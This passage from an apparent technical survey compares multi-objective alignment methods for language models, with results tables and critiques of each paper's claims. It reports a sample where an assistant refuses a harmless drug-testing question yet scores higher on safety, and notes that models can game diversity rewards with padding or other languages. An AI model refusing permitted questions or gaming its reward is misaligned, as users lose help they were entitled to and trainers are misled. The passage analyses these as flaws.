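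The best blend may not match the preference, though. Kong and colleagues tried many blends on each prompt and kept the one with the highest weighted reward. This gave a weighted reward 1.5% to 13.1% higher than setting the blend equal to the preference on a task with helpfulness and safety, and up to 24.7% higher on summarisation. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of many responses to each prompt, which would raise scores even if every blend were equally good. But different prompts plausibly need different blends, since a question about hacking calls for more caution than one about holidays.

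With two adapters and one coefficient, a developer can test eleven evenly spaced blends and see nearly the whole range, so CMA-ES would add little. With 30 coefficients, trying just three values of each would mean testing about 206 trillion combinations, so the developer needs a search. Kong and colleagues cite Akiba and colleagues (2025), who used CMA-ES to find fixed recipes for merging models.

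### Evolutionary Soups

Kong and colleagues replace the fixed blend with a gating network, a small network that chooses a new blend at every layer of the model and for every token. The output of a layer is

o = F(h) + λ₁Δ₁(h) + … + λ_NΔ_N(h),

where h is the model's internal state, F is a frozen block of the original model and Δᵢ is the change that adapter i makes. The gating network reads h and sets the coefficients λ, which sum to one. It can set a coefficient to exactly 0 or 1, so it can also use one adapter alone. For LLaMA-2 7B, the gating network has about 1.05 million weights.

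Kong and colleagues first train one adapter for each objective with reinforcement learning and freeze it. Then they evolve a population of gating networks, 20 for two objectives or 40 for three. Each generation has four steps:

1. Make new gating networks by mixing the weights of two parents at random and adding Gaussian noise to some of them.
2. Draw 1,024 fresh prompts and score both parents and offspring on them.
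3. Discard every network that another one dominates.
4. Build the next population one network at a time, always adding the one that increases the hypervolume most.

The user then states a preference, and the system picks the stored network that best fits it. Evolutionary Soups uses hypervolume and reward models, but it has no archive over measures and does not learn covariances. A full covariance matrix for 1.05 million weights would have about 550 billion distinct entries.

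The fresh prompts deal with two problems that an archive has with noisy scores. Parents and offspring answer the same prompts, so an easy batch does not favour either. The method also discards old scores, so a lucky one lasts only one generation. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a network falls short of every network on the front by at least δ on one objective, Kong and colleagues bound its chance of surviving a generation by luck at

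2 · exp(−2 · 1,024 · δ²).

The bound is 1.2% for a shortfall of 0.05 but 88% for a shortfall of 0.02, and it is uninformative below about 0.018. The drawback is that the parents need new scores every generation, which is practical for 40 networks but not for an archive of 10,000.

Kong and colleagues also tried keeping only networks that scored well both on the current prompts and on average over past generations, with a bonus for long survival. The final front was worse, they think because the rule favoured old networks over promising new ones. Re-scoring an archive could have the same effect.

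The proof that hypervolume never falls between generations, measured on the same prompts, has a gap. Suppose the population has room for two networks and holds (3, 10) and (10, 3), which together have a hypervolume of 51. An offspring at (6, 6) has a hypervolume of 36 on its own, more than either parent's 30, so the greedy rule picks it first. Adding either parent then brings the total to only 48. The greedy rule's 63% guarantee still holds, but the population's hypervolume can fall from one generation to the next.

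### Results on three tasks

The first task scores answers to risky questions for helpfulness and safety. The second scores summaries of news articles for quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source. The third scores a chat assistant for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The table gives two averages over 11 or 21 preferences, on test prompts that the search had not used. The first number is the weighted reward, where higher is better. The second is the Tchebyshev distance, the largest weighted shortfall from the best score on any objective, where lower is better.

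| Method | Helpfulness and safety | Summaries | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.78, 0.14 | 0.73, 0.16 | 0.73, 0.15 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.75, 0.19 | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.17 |
| HoE (gating trained with gradients) | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.22 | 0.69, 0.18 |
| A separate model for each preference | 0.71, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.27 | 0.75, 0.16 |

Evolutionary Soups does better than rewarded soups when balancing several rewards. On the first task, both methods score about 0.98 when only helpfulness counts and 0.96 when only safety counts. With equal weights, Evolutionary Soups scores 0.61 and rewarded soups 0.52.

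Kong and colleagues treat separate training for each preference as an upper bound, but it did worse than Evolutionary Soups on two of the three tasks. They ran it only once, so bad luck or poor settings may explain this. Separate training also took 929 GPU-hours across the tasks, compared with 350 for evolving the gating networks. These figures exclude some shared or initial training for both methods, which took 152 hours for Evolutionary Soups.

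The search on the chat task took 200 GPU-hours on B200s, or about $1,900 at the rental price used earlier. If each generation had as many offspring as parents, that search made 8,400 evaluations and scored 8.6 million responses. The smallest task needed about 1,200 evaluations and 30 GPU-hours. Both searches used far fewer evaluations than the 900,000 in a full MO-CMA-MAE run, but each had only one front to fill.

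### How much hypervolume itself adds

Kong and colleagues repeated the first task on two base models with parts of the method changed. The table gives the hypervolume of the final front.

| Version | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.807 | 0.888 |
| NSGA-II selection instead of hypervolume | 0.786 | 0.879 |
| One blend shared by all layers | 0.654 | 0.871 |
| Gating trained with gradients | 0.603 | 0.846 |

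Selecting by NSGA-II's spacing rule lowered the hypervolume by only 2.6% and 1.1%, and the weighted reward by about half a percent. The full method selects for hypervolume, so comparing hypervolumes favours it. Kong and colleagues do not report how much the NSGA-II version's results varied between runs. With two objectives and 20 solutions, selecting by hypervolume seems to be a small refinement.

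This does not determine its value in MO-CMA-MAE, which also uses hypervolume improvement to guide CMA-ES. The gap might also be larger with three objectives, which this experiment did not test.

Choosing a separate blend for each layer mattered a lot on LLaMA but little on Qwen, where the version with one shared blend had a slightly higher weighted reward than the NSGA-II version. Kong and colleagues took the results in the gradient row from HoE, which trains a separate gating network for each preference. Several things differ at once, so we can't conclude from that row that evolution beats gradients.

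### The same reward models train and judge

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward models guided the search and produced the test scores. Testing on new prompts can detect overfitting to particular questions, but not errors in the reward models. As a partial check, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate sample responses from the first task, and they report that its ratings agreed closely with the reward models' scores.

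The safety model and Claude disagreed on one sample. Asked whether it knew much about drug testing, one version of the assistant explained what drug tests are, and another refused, citing content policy. The safety model gave the refusal 0.81 and the explanation 0.69. Claude rated both fully harmless, at 1.00, but gave the explanation 0.80 for helpfulness and the refusal 0.10.

The refusal has no advantage in Claude's ratings, but it gets a higher safety score in the search, so the search can keep the refusing network as a legitimate trade-off.

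### QD-LLM: an archive of texts

QD-LLM, by Guo and colleagues, organises its archive by measures but has only one objective, so it doesn't need hypervolume. It searches over an eight-token prompt embedding, which Guo and colleagues count as 32,768 numbers. Each cell stores one piece of text and the embeddings that produced it. For stories, the measures include sentiment, formality and readability, and GPT-4 scores quality. For code, quality is whether the program passes its tests.

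The search has a single adaptive step size, which changes by

σ ← σ · exp(0.1 · (p − 0.2)),

where p is the share of recent offspring that improved the archive. Steps grow if more than 20% succeed and shrink otherwise. About a third of the time, the search instead tries eight small random changes, observes how the measures of the text respond, and moves towards a sparsely filled part of the archive. It never learns a covariance matrix.

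Guo and colleagues compare it with QDAIF, a 2024 method by Bradley and colleagues in which language models both write the texts and judge them. QDAIF searches over text and does not change the model's embeddings. The results below are averages over 30 runs, each with Llama 3 70B and 500 evaluations.

| Method | Code: total score, coverage | Stories: total score, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| QD-LLM | 26.3, 41% | 63.3, 52% |
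| CMA-ME, adapted to embeddings | 19.8, 30% | 46.2, 39% |
| QDAIF | 18.6, 28% | 44.8, 37% |

Total score divided by coverage is nearly the same for QD-LLM and QDAIF on both tasks. The text in each filled cell is therefore about equally good, and QD-LLM's gain comes from filling more cells, as MO-CMA-MAE's gain over MOME did. On code, QD-LLM still scored 22.1 without evolving the embeddings, so that step accounts for 4.2 of the 7.7 points between QD-LLM and QDAIF.

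The choice of measures may explain some of the rest. Guo and colleagues say that the CMA-ME version lacked their combined measures, and they do not describe sorting every method's texts into the same set of cells. If they calculated each method's coverage using that method's own measures, the percentages are not comparable.

On stories, the CMA-ME version has three of the four parts of the proposed search: covariance learning, an archive and a learned scorer. But 500 evaluations are far too few to learn anything useful about the covariance of 32,768 parameters, so its defeat is almost no evidence about how CMA-ES would perform with 30.

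Llama 3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token, not the 4,096 that Guo and colleagues list, so eight tokens would need 65,536. Each targeted change takes nine extra model calls, which should add about 1,575 calls to the basic 500. That makes the reported total of 590 even less plausible.

Their smoothness test is hard to interpret too. They made 1,000 random changes to the embeddings, estimated slopes from small differences, and found that the slopes varied by about 31% of their average, from which they conclude that the landscape is smooth enough for adaptive steps. But on a pass-or-fail score, a slope estimated from a small difference is either zero or very large. Even if the score were perfectly linear, its steepness along random directions would vary by about 76% of the average, so the 31% must describe some other quantity.

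In follow-up tests, programs from QD-LLM's archive exercised an average of 4.2 edge cases per function, compared with 3.1 for QDAIF's. A smaller model trained on them solved 68.2% of held-out problems, compared with 63.0%. These benefits come from varied texts. A developer looking for a formal assistant would also need to know whether the embeddings that produced a formal story would make the model formal on other prompts, which the archive does not show.

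### PAMA and adaptive reward weights

If the developer can compute gradients, a simple approach is to train the assistant on a weighted sum of the rewards. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that recomputes the weights during training instead of fixing them. PAMA starts from each response's advantages, which measure how far it scored above or below expectation on each reward. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible.

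If a single response has advantages of 3 and 1, this rule puts all the weight on the second, and the response counts as 1. If the advantages are 3 and −2, the response counts as zero. The assistant therefore learns only from responses that did better than expected on every reward. An older method with the same aim requires a separate gradient over all the model's parameters for each reward, while PAMA requires only the advantages.

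He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA's training converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective, though a larger change might. The training produces a single compromise that the user cannot adjust afterwards, so PAMA has only one of the four parts, the reward models.

In tests on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and the older kind of method. Each test paired a reward for sentiment, humour or harmlessness with a reward for long answers. That pairing is a weak test of balancing human values, because people don't generally want answers to be as long as possible.

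Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Their reimplementation of PAMA reached 36% accuracy, compared with 83% for GRPO with fixed weights. They had no access to the original code, so the low accuracy may be due to their reimplementation.

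Their own method uses hypervolume. After each training step, it tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume the result adds to the best earlier ones. It then multiplies the next step's rewards by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(hypervolume improvement),

which lies between 0.5 and 2. Compared with fixed weights, this improved the average on all three objectives in four of nine settings and gave mixed results in the other five.

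Three of the nine settings used GRPO. The multiplier should have no effect in standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a factor applied to every reward cancels out. Any difference in those settings may just be variation between runs. With the other two algorithms, the multiplier acts much like a change in learning rate. It can speed up training when the front is advancing, but it doesn't steer the model towards the missing trade-offs.

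### Fine-tuning on expected hypervolume

Kong and colleagues argue that gradient training cannot reach parts of a front that bend inwards, because it maximises a weighted sum. The limit belongs to the weighted sum, however, and gradient training can use other rewards. Guevara and colleagues use expected hypervolume. If the model produces n independent samples, the quantity to maximise is

F = E[HV({x₁, …, x_n})],

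minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The value of one sample now depends on the others, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't handle directly. Guevara and colleagues prove that, for a small change to the model, the right reward for a sample x is

n · E[HVI(x, A)],

where A is a set of n − 1 other samples from the current model. Their method, HVFT, draws several such sets and holds them fixed, then trains the model on this reward with an existing single-reward method. It then draws new sets from the updated model and repeats the process. The model needs gradients, but the scorers don't.

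In the earlier front of (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), no weighted sum selects the middle point. If the model currently produces only the two ends, half the time each, and n is 10, the nine other samples nearly always include both ends. On average, another (2, 8) then adds 0.02 to the hypervolume, while (4, 4) adds 4.02. The reward therefore pushes the model towards (4, 4). Guevara and colleagues do not discuss inward-bending fronts, but this follows from their formula.

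The formula also explains why the model doesn't then produce only (4, 4). If one sample covers a given point of objective space with probability S, n samples cover it with probability 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ. With n = 10, raising S from 0 to 0.1 raises this probability from 0 to 65%, but raising S from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly changes it. The reward therefore favours trade-offs that the model rarely produces.

HVFT was tested on peptides with five objectives and on small molecules with two or three, using three runs each. For samples of 100, it had the highest hypervolume on all five tasks. On the peptides it reached 11.2 to 11.7, while the best competing method reached 7.6 to 8.9. On molecules with two objectives the gap was much smaller, with HVFT at 3.42 and the best competing method at 3.34.

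Hypervolume alone did not guarantee variety in the designs. Diversity rose from the original model's 60 to between 65 and 93 on peptides, but fell from 266 to 155 on molecules with two objectives. Two molecules can have different scores but similar structures, and HVFT does nothing to make the structures differ. HVFT also used the same learned predictors for training and testing on peptides, so its gains there could include over-optimisation.

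None of these tests used a language model. HVFT applied to the assistant would produce one model that answers the same prompt sometimes more helpfully and sometimes more cautiously. That suits a user who can look at ten answers and pick one, but a user who sees only one answer would get a random trade-off between helpfulness and caution.

### Rewarding diversity during reinforcement learning

Other methods reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one language model to play several numbered roles. The instruction says only which number the role has, and six roles answer each prompt. The total reward for an answer is

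quality + gate × diversity − penalties,

with weights on the first two terms.

An answer's diversity depends on how far its meaning is from that of the most similar of the other five answers. If two roles give nearly the same answer, neither gets much reward, even if a third role answers completely differently. GRPO then trains the model on the six rewards, and over time the roles diverge.

The gate is 1 if a separate reward model scores the answer above a threshold for that prompt, and 0 otherwise. The threshold starts from the lowest score among five answers by the original model. The gate therefore excludes answers much worse than usual without requiring every role to match the original model's best answer.

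MoDA uses the gate because diversity scores are easy to game. According to *Forty Shades of Blue*, a model can look diverse by answering in another language, padding its answers, or writing irrelevant or malformed text. MoDA therefore also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and any mention of the role number. An earlier method, Darling, multiplies quality by diversity. If both range from 0 to 1, a poor but strange answer with quality 0.3 and diversity 0.8 would score 0.24, the same as a good but ordinary answer with quality 0.8 and diversity 0.3. MoDA would give the poor answer no diversity reward if its quality fell below the threshold.

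The tests used Qwen3-8B. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. Compared with DivPO, which trains on pairs of answers chosen for quality and diversity, MoDA raised the average semantic distance from 0.274 to 0.482. MoDA's training reward is also a semantic distance, so some of this gain may come from optimising the measure itself. The estimated effective number of distinct answers, a separate measure, rose from 2.9 to 4.4. The added variety did not reduce general ability, as average accuracy on seven general tests was 7 points above DivPO's and 10 above the original model's.

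MoDA is much simpler than an archive. It trains one model, which gives ordinary single answers when the role number is left out. But the style of each role isn't set in advance, as it is for each cell in an archive, so a developer can't expect brief, formal answers from role 4 unless training happens to produce them. MoDA also has a single quality score, so a developer can't use it to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness.

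### The methods side by side

In the table, "gradients" means gradients through the language model or other generator. None of these methods needs gradients through the scorers. The compute figures come from the experiments described above, so they depend on model size and hardware as well as the method.

| Method | What it searches or trains | Gradients | Rewards | Form of diversity | Evaluation cost |
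|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-CMA-MAE | 100 parameters in most tests | No | 2–3 | A Pareto set in every cell of an archive | 80,000–900,000 solutions |
| Rewarded soups | One adapter per reward, then a fixed blend | To train the adapters | 2–3 | Blends between the adapters | No search; 25–77 GPU-hours of training per task |
| Evolutionary Soups | A gating network with 1.05 million weights | To train the adapters | 2–3 | One front of up to 20 or 40 settings | 30–200 GPU-hours per task after training the adapters |
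| QD-LLM | About 32,000 numbers in a prompt embedding | No | 1 | One text in every cell of an archive | 500 evaluations, some with several model calls |
| PAMA | A language model | Yes | 2 | None | About one ordinary reinforcement learning run |
| Hypervolume-guided weights | A language model | Yes | 3 | A front of saved checkpoints | One reinforcement learning run, with validation at every step |
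| HVFT | A generator of molecules or peptides | Yes | 2–5 | Varied samples from one model | Repeated rounds of fine-tuning, with new comparison samples each round |
| MoDA | A language model | Yes | 1, plus diversity | Six numbered roles | Six responses per training prompt |
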